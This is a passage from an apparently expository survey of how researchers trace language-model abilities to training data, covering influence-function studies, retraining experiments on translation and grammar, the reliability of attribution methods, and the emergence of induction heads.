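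They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01 per cent. They used a larger language model and a keyword search to find possible matches, which they checked by hand. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Its factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains why they found fewer of the answers.

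These results are evidence against memorisation only if the sample contained answers that the models could have memorised. The researchers searched part of the sample outside the top 500 documents and found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations, they found just three steps. The contrast between facts and reasoning is therefore most informative for arithmetic. For the other two tasks, the answers may have ranked low because the sample barely contained them.

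The scores themselves provide better evidence of a general method. Ruis and colleagues compared the scores of all five million documents for every pair of questions. If a document was influential for one slope question, it tended to be influential for others with different numbers. The same was true of most other pairs of reasoning questions from the same task, but not of most pairs of factual questions. Similar wording was not the main reason, because control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning mostly showed no such correlation. Some of the correlation seemed to come from how the models laid out their working.

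Many of the influential documents also explained the method. All 20 slope questions for the larger model, and 16 for the smaller one, had at least one document among their top 100 that showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. One such document was a JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line between them. Since these documents demonstrate the skill, they suggest direct learning.

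Code was important for all the reasoning tasks, including those with no obvious connection to programming. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential about ten times as often as chance would predict, and other sources of code about twice as often. The influence of code suggests that diffuse learning also contributed, since most code does not show how to solve a linear equation. However, code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so adding code may not always help.

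On average, each document had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, after adjusting for how much information the answers contained. Influence also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Ruis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason.

In the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total positive influence on reasoning than on factual answers, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning draws on more documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in training before a model memorises it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also say the result could be noise. For the question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the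 problem.

The most serious objection is that the five million documents sampled are only part of the training data, so the models may look up answers to reasoning questions in rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues reply that the influential documents they found are clearly relevant, that scores correlate within tasks but mostly not for the control questions, and that the sample contained steps from many answers that were not influential. They also think a model is unlikely to rely on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. That is convincing for simple arithmetic. For the other tasks, the correlations show that the models use something in common across questions, but they don't rule out that a few unsampled documents also mattered a great deal for particular questions.

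Ruis and colleagues checked the method by retraining models, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with and without the most influential passages. Removing the top 300 raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, to 23.05, compared with 22.15 after removing 300 at random. They also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks, and removing the most influential examples lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones. These tests support the rankings in general, but they do not show that the 7- or 35-billion-parameter model would lose its ability to calculate slopes if it were trained without the documents about slopes.

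### Changing the examples and training again

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can change the training data based on influence scores and measure the effect. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They estimated each example's influence on correct solutions to other problems.

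Mathematics and programming examples each had some influence on the other subject. Hard problems of both kinds had the most influence on mathematics, while easy programming problems had the most influence on programming. The researchers therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, keeping the total at 17,000. As a check, they also made the opposite changes. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on two AIME competitions, MATH500 (another mathematics test) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

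| Model and fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B, easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder mathematics, easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14B, easier mathematics, harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

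Kou and colleagues emphasise that the recommended changes doubled the smaller model's score on AIME 2024, from three of the 30 problems to six. The opposite changes also raised the smaller model's scores on both AIME competitions, so these gains are weak evidence that the influence scores were right. The programming results are more convincing because harder code lowered both models' scores. But the researchers changed the mathematics and the code together, so the experiment does not show which change was responsible.

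Kou and colleagues also tested a more specific prediction. In the worked solutions, DeepSeek-R1 often tries a different approach after reaching the right answer. The influence scores suggested that these passages helped, although other researchers had dismissed them as wasteful. When Kou and colleagues cut the passages and fine-tuned the model again, its score fell from 77.2 to 73.8 per cent on MATH500 and from 33.8 to 32.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench. This is causal evidence that the passages were useful, although cutting them also left the model with less text to learn from. The experiment doesn't show where the model got its mathematical ability before fine-tuning.

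### How far the estimates can be trusted

To measure how often a method finds the right documents, researchers need to know which ones those are. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. Because the functions were made up, the model could only have learned about them from these documents.

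With one document per function, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per function, fewer than 10 per cent of its top 50 were correct. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. The effect of redundancy matters for emergent capabilities because when a model learns a skill from thousands of documents, those documents are extremely redundant.

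BM25 did well throughout, but mainly because each invented function had a unique name. No such word marks the documents that teach subtraction.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the effect that made a "blue" sentence less influential than a "grey" one. The standard loss multiplies the gradient for each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 99 per cent, the token that states the fact counts for a hundredth as much as it otherwise would. Less relevant tokens in the same document can then outweigh it.

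They removed the factor by calculating gradients from a different loss, −log(p/(1 − p)), and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per function and misleading wording, these two changes raised the success rate of the simplest gradient method from 1 to 100 per cent.

The new loss also helped with real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from a set of fine-tuning data, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by 8 per cent with TRAK's original ranking and by 40 per cent with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the fall from 30 to 46 per cent. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC with the standard loss, as did Ruis and colleagues, so their lists may have missed documents from which the models learned something thoroughly. But Yu and colleagues tested only facts with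 one-token answers, and the improvement may be smaller for a long piece of reasoning.

Other comparisons have produced different rankings of the methods. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and traced whole sentences the models wrote. On a model trained on Wikipedia text, a training step on the top ten passages chosen by a version of TrackStar changed the probability of the sentence by 8.9 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for random passages and 57 per cent for BM25's choices. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found that TrackStar's passages had more effect than BM25's. The two results are not directly comparable, because the version that Berdoz and colleagues tested lacked one of TrackStar's corrections, and they counted decreases in probability as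 well as increases.

Berdoz and colleagues proposed a method that works in the opposite direction, starting from a sentence the model wrote. They briefly train one copy of the finished model to make that sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two. On the Wikipedia model, the method's top ten passages changed the sentence's probability by 78 per cent. The researchers also tested the method on four texts from a model trained on literature. Retraining that model from scratch without the selected passages did more damage than retraining it without those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. Four texts from a very small model are not much evidence, but few studies have made this comparison for pretraining.

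Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning, and shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, but those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. An investigator who uses only one method can therefore get a list of documents ranked as influential that another reasonable method would not produce. Low agreement does not show which list is right, and none of these comparisons used pretraining data.

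Finding the document that contains a fact is hard, even without trying to show that the document caused the model's answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and then asked the models questions about the articles. The corpus also contained misleading articles on the same topics, with the crucial facts removed or altered. The best ordinary search method ranked the right article in its top ten 37 per cent of the time, averaged over plain and disguised questions. A program that the researchers trained for the task raised this to 52 per cent.

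Even an accurate list of influential documents may be a poor guide to what to delete. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to look for the text behind toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half of them reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Some documents had scored highly because of common function words or a few unusual tokens in harmless text. The influence scores proved more useful when, instead of removing whole documents, the researchers discouraged the model from learning particular clusters of tokens, about 2 per cent of the total. Toxicity then fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original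 level.

Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. calculated influence only through the layers that process each token separately. They treated attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, as fixed, so a document that helped a model mainly by changing its attention would receive too low a score. This is a further problem for tracing emergent capabilities, because copied attention patterns made an ability appear earlier in experiments by Baherwani et al. Another study estimates influence on induction heads, which are part of the attention layers, instead of on written answers.

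The estimates also start from the finished model, so Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of components that work together. Matlin and colleagues note that documents that helped a model acquire an ability may become redundant once the model has it. An older method, TracIn, compares gradients at several points during training and could in principle detect such documents, but it found few of the right documents in Yu and colleagues' tests with the standard loss. A study of grammar checks the estimates by retraining models.

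Researchers can measure influence earlier in training or in a smaller model. They can calculate which passages would make a correct answer more likely even if the model never gives that answer, as Grosse and colleagues did with their smallest model. But Matlin and colleagues warn that attribution becomes less informative when accuracy is near chance. It is therefore least informative just before an ability emerges, when researchers would most want to find the documents that are about to produce it.

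## Retraining models without the suspected examples

An influence score predicts what a model would do if its training text had been different, and retraining the model on different text tests that prediction. The experimenter has to find nearly all the suspected text and decide what to replace it with, and experiments on translation show how hard both can be.

### French in an English corpus

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, could do rudimentary translation without training designed for the task. This was surprising because its developers had removed non-English pages from its 40-gigabyte corpus. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues ran a language detector on the remaining text and found only about ten megabytes of French, or 0.025 per cent of the corpus.

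Some of this French came with a translation. One English page contained the sentence "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" followed by "I'm not a fool" in brackets. Another compared the word "perfume" with the French "parfum".

The researchers scored GPT-2's translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one written by a person. BLEU calculates the share of the model's single words that also occur in the human translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares, lowers it if the translation is too short, and multiplies by 100. For example, shares of 60, 35, 20 and 12 per cent give a score of about 27.

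GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU when translating from English into French, slightly worse than a system that replaces each word using an automatically compiled dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English because it could already write good English. The best system that had learned without translated sentences scored 33.5. GPT-2 could plausibly have learned to translate from the small amount of French in its training data, but Radford and colleagues did not retrain it without that French to test this.

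### Removing the translations

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) ran such a test on smaller versions of Google's PaLM. They first searched for translations in PaLM's corpus of 780 billion tokens. A program labelled each token with its language and selected passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. These made up 1.4 per cent of all passages.

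The researchers read 100 of the English–French passages and found that 55 contained no translation. In many of these, an English text cited a French title or name, or unrelated text in the two languages appeared on the same web page. Twenty passages contained translations, and another 20 contained French and English text with related meanings, such as a summary. The language detector had mislabeled most of the other five.

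A second program searched PaLM's training corpus for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. It found more than 30 million translated pairs, in 0.34 per cent of all passages, although PaLM's developers had not set out to include translation exercises. To check the quality of the pairs, Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French–English ones. It scored 37.3 BLEU, nearly as high as the 38.1 scored by a system trained on as many pairs from a standard collection.

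For the retraining test, the researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each. They kept the amount of text constant by replacing whatever they removed. In one corpus, they replaced passages containing translations with other bilingual passages. In the next, they replaced all bilingual passages with foreign-language text. In the last, they used English text to replace everything the detector had identified as foreign or bilingual.

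The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No detected translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No detected bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| No detected foreign-language text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

(The paper also reports scores with five examples in the prompt, but for translation into English the columns for the last two corpora are identical, which suggests a copying error.)

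The passages with translations made up only 0.5 per cent of the training text, yet removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. Because the replacement text was also bilingual, this is strong evidence that the model learned directly from the translations. The larger model lost only 1.8 points, so it evidently either learned most of the same material in another way or needed far fewer translations to learn it.

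When a language had less text in the corpus, the larger model depended more on translations. For a middle group of eleven languages, including Russian, Chinese and Arabic, removing the translations lowered its score from 13.0 to 10.2, a loss of more than a fifth. The comparison between model sizes is also rough, because BLEU counts four-word matches and so has some of the same distortion as exact-match scoring.

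For translation out of English, the effect of removing translations from the training data depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained no examples, the removal made no clear difference to the smaller model's translations into the four main languages. With five examples in the prompt, the removal lowered the model's score from 30.9 to 18.7 on chrF, a scale based on matching runs of characters. One likely reason is that a model given no examples may answer in the wrong language, so its score mostly reflects whether it understood the task. Even the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM wrote in the right language only 69 per cent of the time with the standard prompt.

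### Text that the filter missed

The larger model's score of 17.3 after training on supposedly English text is hard to explain if it never read another language. The ability survived only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from these languages' similarities to English, from foreign text their detector missed, or from both.

Language detectors could miss a large amount of text. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens in large corpora that developers had treated as English. These tokens made up less than 1 per cent of the text, which is within the error rate of good language detectors. Models performed better in languages that had more text in their training data. If a detector missed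 foreign text amounting to 0.1 per cent of a 105-billion-token corpus, about 100 million foreign tokens would remain.

The result for translations is also hard to interpret, because the program could not detect translated phrases shorter than a sentence or translations between two foreign languages. The larger model may have learned from these remaining translations, which would still be direct learning. Or it may have learned how the languages correspond from separate text in each, which would be diffuse learning. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because a larger model may need fewer examples of either kind.

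Removal can be incomplete even when the target is a single fact. In *Rewriting History* (2025), researchers added or removed training documents about particular facts and then tracked whether models learned those facts. Adding documents generally promoted learning and removing them suppressed it. However, some models failed to learn a fact despite the added documents, and others learned a fact even after the researchers had removed the documents they could find about it.

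### Direct and indirect evidence for grammar

Grammar is easier to test because a program can recognise many constructions from sentence structure, and small models already learn a good deal of it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) uses linguists' distinction between direct and indirect evidence, which comes from research on how children learn language. Direct evidence is a sentence that contains the pattern to be learned, while indirect evidence is one that doesn't but still helps the learner infer it.

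In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models need direct examples of a grammatical pattern to learn it. For each of 15 patterns, they filtered out the sentences containing it from a collection of Wikipedia text and trained new models on the rest. The models mostly kept the ability to handle the missing pattern, with generally modest losses of accuracy.

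For some patterns, such as the passive, the filters removed only sentences that used the test's vocabulary. Those results show that a model can apply a construction to new words, but not that it can learn the construction without seeing it. For other patterns, the filters removed the construction regardless of its wording, so the models must have learned from other sentences or from the few that the filters missed.

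In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with text meant to resemble what young children hear and read. They removed direct evidence for four patterns and trained models on 10, 30 or 50 million words. Their transformers, the type of network that most language models use, still scored above chance on all four. Restoring the direct evidence had no consistent effect.

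However, some of these models showed little of the tested ability even when trained with direct evidence. One test used yes/no questions formed from sentences with two auxiliary verbs, such as "did" and "can". After training on 50 million words, the transformers preferred the grammatical question 53.8 per cent of the time without direct evidence and 54.1 per cent with it, while guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-2, which was trained on far more text, scored 78.7 per cent. The similar scores on the small corpus therefore cannot show whether GPT-2 needed direct evidence to learn the pattern.

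Other experiments have found that models learn little from indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the study by Oba and colleagues as finding only weak generalisation, and several others in which generalisation failed for particular constructions. Whether indirect evidence is enough seems to depend on the pattern and on what else is in the corpus.

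### Learning "a beautiful five days"

An experiment on an unusual English phrase shows where a model can find indirect evidence. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days" but accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" seems to clash with the plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 phrases of this form in a corpus of 100 million words. They appeared in about 0.02 per cent of its sentences and other utterances.

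They tested models on more than 2,000 phrases of the same form that did not occur in the corpus. To get a point, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to all four altered versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and one each without the article, the adjective or the number. Guessing would earn a point 6.25 per cent of the time. They corrected the scores for how common the individual words were in each training corpus.

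Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 per cent, and models trained without the 2,448 phrases scored 47 per cent. The scoring makes the loss look larger than it is, because a model got credit only when it was right on all four comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, accuracy on each one would have fallen only from about 91 to 83 per cent.

Misra and Mahowald checked whether the second group of models had learned from phrases that the filter had missed. They estimated that it had missed at most 300. To see how much so few phrases could matter, they replaced 300 of the 2,448 phrases with versions in an ungrammatical word order, using a different wrong order in each of two experiments. The results barely changed, so missed phrases are unlikely to explain the score of 47 per cent.

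In another test, they reordered the words in all the phrases they had found, producing ones like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on these scored only 37 per cent on new phrases in that order, even though they had seen it repeatedly. Models that had never seen the real construction scored higher on the real one, which suggests that the rest of English gave them useful evidence for it.

To find that evidence, the researchers removed other kinds of sentence along with the original phrases:

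| Also removed | Number of utterances | Effect on the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few days" | 55,373 | Models rated it clearly lower |
| The same, plus sentences like "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Models rated it clearly lower |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Models rated it clearly lower |
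| Unrelated text chosen at random | 571,874 | Much smaller than for the three groups above |

The researchers replaced the removed examples with extra copies of other text, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens. In phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "6 months is a long time", a plural quantity acts as a single unit, which may help a model accept "a" before "five days". Part of the ability also came from a simpler pattern. Adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers did, which makes "a beautiful five" more natural than "a five beautiful".

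These removals had much less effect if the original 2,448 phrases stayed in the corpus. Direct and indirect evidence could partly replace each other, so an experimenter who removed only one kind would underestimate how much models could learn from it. When Misra and Mahowald kept only half of the phrases, models usually learned the construction better if the words in that half were more varied.

### Finding indirect evidence without guessing

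Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might help before removing them. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions to find candidate sentences for the 15 patterns Patil and colleagues had studied. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia.

Each test was a pair of sentences, such as "Carlos said that Lori helped him" and the ungrammatical "Carlos said that Lori helped himself". A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. A pass or fail can't show a small improvement, so the researchers based the influence scores on the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. They used some pairs to calculate the scores and kept the rest to test the retrained models.

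For each pattern, they set aside the direct evidence and removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights, with the text in the same order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and all five models. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows accuracy on six of the patterns.

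| Pattern (ungrammatical form after the slash) | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Influential indirect sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dress / dresses crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Raymond is selling this sketch / sketches | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 77.4% | 77.9% | 61.7% |
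| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

The loss was also specific to the pattern. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by a median of 0.3, so the sentences were not just useful as general training text. When two patterns were closely related, such as "this sketch" and "this lucky guy", removing the influential sentences for one also lowered accuracy on the other by about 8 points.

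The largest losses are harder to interpret. A model that no longer knew a rule should choose the grammatical sentence about half the time, but on the last pattern in the table the retrained models chose it only 6.3 per cent of the time, so they had acquired a strong preference for the wrong sentence. After retraining, accuracy was below 50 per cent only on the five patterns with the largest losses, and on one of these it had been below 50 per cent before the removal. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that where the models had barely learned a pattern, the removal may have changed their preferences about the test's stock sentence frames instead of their grammar.

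The other ten patterns provide better evidence. On these, the models lost 3 to 17 points more than with random removal, but still scored 57 to 92 per cent. The 60,000 sentences therefore contributed to the models' performance on these patterns but were not essential to it.

Many of the influential sentences shared part of the structure of the pattern they supported. One test required models to recognise that "themselves" refers to the patients in a sentence like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence for this pattern, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the same kind of pronoun but no clause beginning with "who". Across the 11 patterns where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the structural conditions of the direct-evidence filter at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.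 They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the tests than random sentences did.

Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the tests usually did little damage, so a text search would have been a poor way to find the sentences that mattered, even though it could cover the whole corpus.

Some of the evidence counted as indirect only because of how the researchers defined the filter. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" shows "those" with a plural noun, just as the tests do, but the filter missed it because "products" was not on its word list. The researchers did not check a sample of the influential sentences by hand, so the amount of direct evidence among them is unknown. The direct evidence that the filters did catch was far more influential than its frequency would suggest. For sentences beginning "There are" or similar, it made up 1.2 per cent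 of the corpus but 90 per cent of the hundred most influential sentences.

Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences of direct evidence for each of the five patterns that had that many. This did less damage than removing the indirect sentences. But they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones by influence, so the comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is generally more useful. In four of the five cases, better selection could explain at least some of the difference. Removing the most influential direct sentences would be a fairer test.

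Even so, the experiment shows that influence scores can find the causes of diffuse learning as a group. The researchers did not need to know in advance what the useful sentences looked like. For two patterns, removing only the top 20,000 sentences caused about 60 per cent of the damage done by removing all 60,000, so the contribution was concentrated near the top of the ranking but continued far down it. The experiment does not show what any one sentence contributed.

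### The effect of one example

The effect of one example can be measured, but it is tiny. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 models with 124 million parameters. Early in the training of 24 of them, they replaced one of the 256 sequences in a single batch with one containing a 194-token passage. Each model's passage was either ordinary prose about a real subject, similar prose about an invented subject, or random keyboard characters. The other eight models had no insertion, and each shared its random seed with one model from each of the other groups.

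Fifty training steps after seeing a prose passage, models predicted it slightly better than counterparts that had not seen it. Their loss on the passage was about 0.04 lower, which makes each token about 4 per cent more likely on average. The difference appeared with all eight seeds but faded as training continued. If one exposure has such a small effect on how well a model predicts the passage itself, its effect on a general skill will usually be far too small to measure.

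The inserted sequence still changed the course of training. By one measure, the parameters of paired models moved apart by up to 44 per cent of the distance between models with different random seeds. But the barrier between paired models, a measure of how much the loss rises between their two sets of parameters, was at most 3 per cent as high as the barrier between models with different seeds. A small change to the corpus can therefore alter many parameters without producing a very different model.

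### What small models leave open

The grammar experiment needed 275 training runs, even though it tested groups of sentences and used very small models. The training took Dai and colleagues about 5,700 processor-hours, while calculating the influence scores took 190 hours on a different type of processor. They say they couldn't do the same validation at a larger scale with the computing resources they had.

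The translation models were much larger, but still small compared with models that typically show emergent abilities. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 5·10^21 operations, roughly a quarter of the amount at which GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers. The researchers trained it on no more text than the smaller model and say it was probably undertrained as a result. Trials that remove whole dangerous subjects from the training data have used more computation, but they test whether a broad filter works, not which examples taught an ability.

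Findings from small models may carry over to larger ones. Dai and colleagues cite work by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry in which changes to the training data affected small and large models in correlated ways. But a correlation across many changes does not guarantee that a large model needs the same examples as a small one. Removing translations severely harmed the 1-billion-parameter model but did much less harm to the 8-billion-parameter one. Dai and colleagues used only one model size, so their experiment cannot show whether the 60,000 sentences would matter less to a larger model. Influence estimates also suggest that larger models learn from passages with less obvious connections to the task, and a ranking from a small model could miss those passages.

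Emergent capabilities create a further problem because small models, by definition, lack them. Removing text from a small model's corpus therefore can't show which examples such a capability depends on. Experimenters may be able to measure a slight rise in the probability of the right answer before the capability appears, but the text that causes this rise may not be the text that a larger model needs to complete the task. Finding that text requires retraining at a scale where the capability is present.

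## Comparing training runs to see when a capability appears

Most emergent capabilities appear only in models that are too large to retrain, but in-context learning is an exception. Networks with just two layers acquire it early in training. Researchers can therefore save frequent copies of a model, find the stretch of training in which the ability appears, and rerun that stretch with different text. They can also repeat the whole run with the same text and a different random seed to measure how much the result depends on factors other than the text.

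In-context learning also affects tests of many other capabilities. GPT-3's developers, for example, tested addition and translation by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. A small model may fail the addition test because it cannot add or because it cannot use the examples.

### How an induction head works

A transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. For every token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information from those with the highest weights.

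A model given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" can predict "sat" without knowing anything about cats. It does this with two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". The second, called the induction head, uses the current token, "cat", to find an earlier token that followed "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones, so the model does not need to have stored the phrase.

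Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the later token, on average, a probability about 50 per cent higher than the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models of different sizes ended with about the same gap, so by this measure in-context learning emerges during training but hardly depends on size. Models with only one layer developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

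The models' predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "the Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could contain an induction head, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. Some small models went through the same change when trained on a different dataset, which suggests that no particular document is responsible.

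### Text that favours in-context learning

If no single document is responsible, a general property of the text might be, such as the bursts and rare classes mentioned earlier. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested these properties in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used images of handwritten characters, which let them control every training sequence. Each sequence contained eight characters with numbers as labels, and the model had to give the label of a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times, so the model could either copy the label from the sequence or recall it from training. They then tested the model on new characters with random labels, which it could not have learned in training.

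Models did better on this test as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600. Giving each class several possible labels also helped. In most of the experiments, models that improved at using the sequence got worse at recalling labels from training. Models had both abilities when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not acquire in-context learning from the same data, so the ability depends on architecture as well as data.

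In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar property in ordinary text. They define a parallel structure as two phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one step on the earlier phrases in a passage and checked whether it then predicted the later ones better.

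The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrases with a random token and trained four GPT-2 models further on the altered text. Across nine simple tasks, such as turning "fly" into "flew" by following examples in the prompt, accuracy above guessing fell by 51 per cent on average. Replacing the same number of tokens at random reduced it by only 1.5 per cent. Accuracy still fell by 38 per cent when the researchers left pairs ending in the same two words intact, so exact repetition did not explain the whole effect. When they fine-tuned the models on each task instead of giving examples in the prompt, both kinds of replacement led to similar accuracy. The models could therefore still learn the tasks, but had become worse at learning them from a prompt.

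Chen, Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train from scratch, so their causal evidence is about an ability that the models already had. They chose random tokens because these make a model unlearn the patterns, but a model that has learned to expect a broken pattern may behave differently from one that never encountered the pattern.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did train from scratch. They generated text from the word-pair statistics of real English and varied two quantities. Frequency is the share of positions where a token recurs after an earlier appearance in the same sequence. Reliability is the probability that the same token follows it again, as "sat" follows the second "cat". After training 60 small models, they found a fairly clear boundary between those that formed induction heads and those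 that did not:

reliability needed ≈ 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The formula predicts that the heads will form only if the same continuation follows a recurring token about 37 per cent of the time when tokens recur at 10 per cent of positions, or about 89 per cent of the time when they recur at only 1 per cent. The formula is approximate, since at a recurrence frequency of 10 per cent the heads formed once this reliability reached 30 per cent. No model formed them when reliability was 10 per cent, however often tokens recurred.

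Different datasets can produce the same change because the change depends on whether the whole corpus crosses the boundary. Removing a document matters only if it pushes the corpus across, and removing a single document from a large corpus will almost never do that.

### Tracing an induction head to training sequences

Documents may still differ in how much they contribute. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ranked individual training sequences by their influence on one attention head. They used the influence formula but changed f to measure how strongly the head promotes the correct token when a random sequence repeats. They computed the gradients and the Hessian only for that head's parameters.

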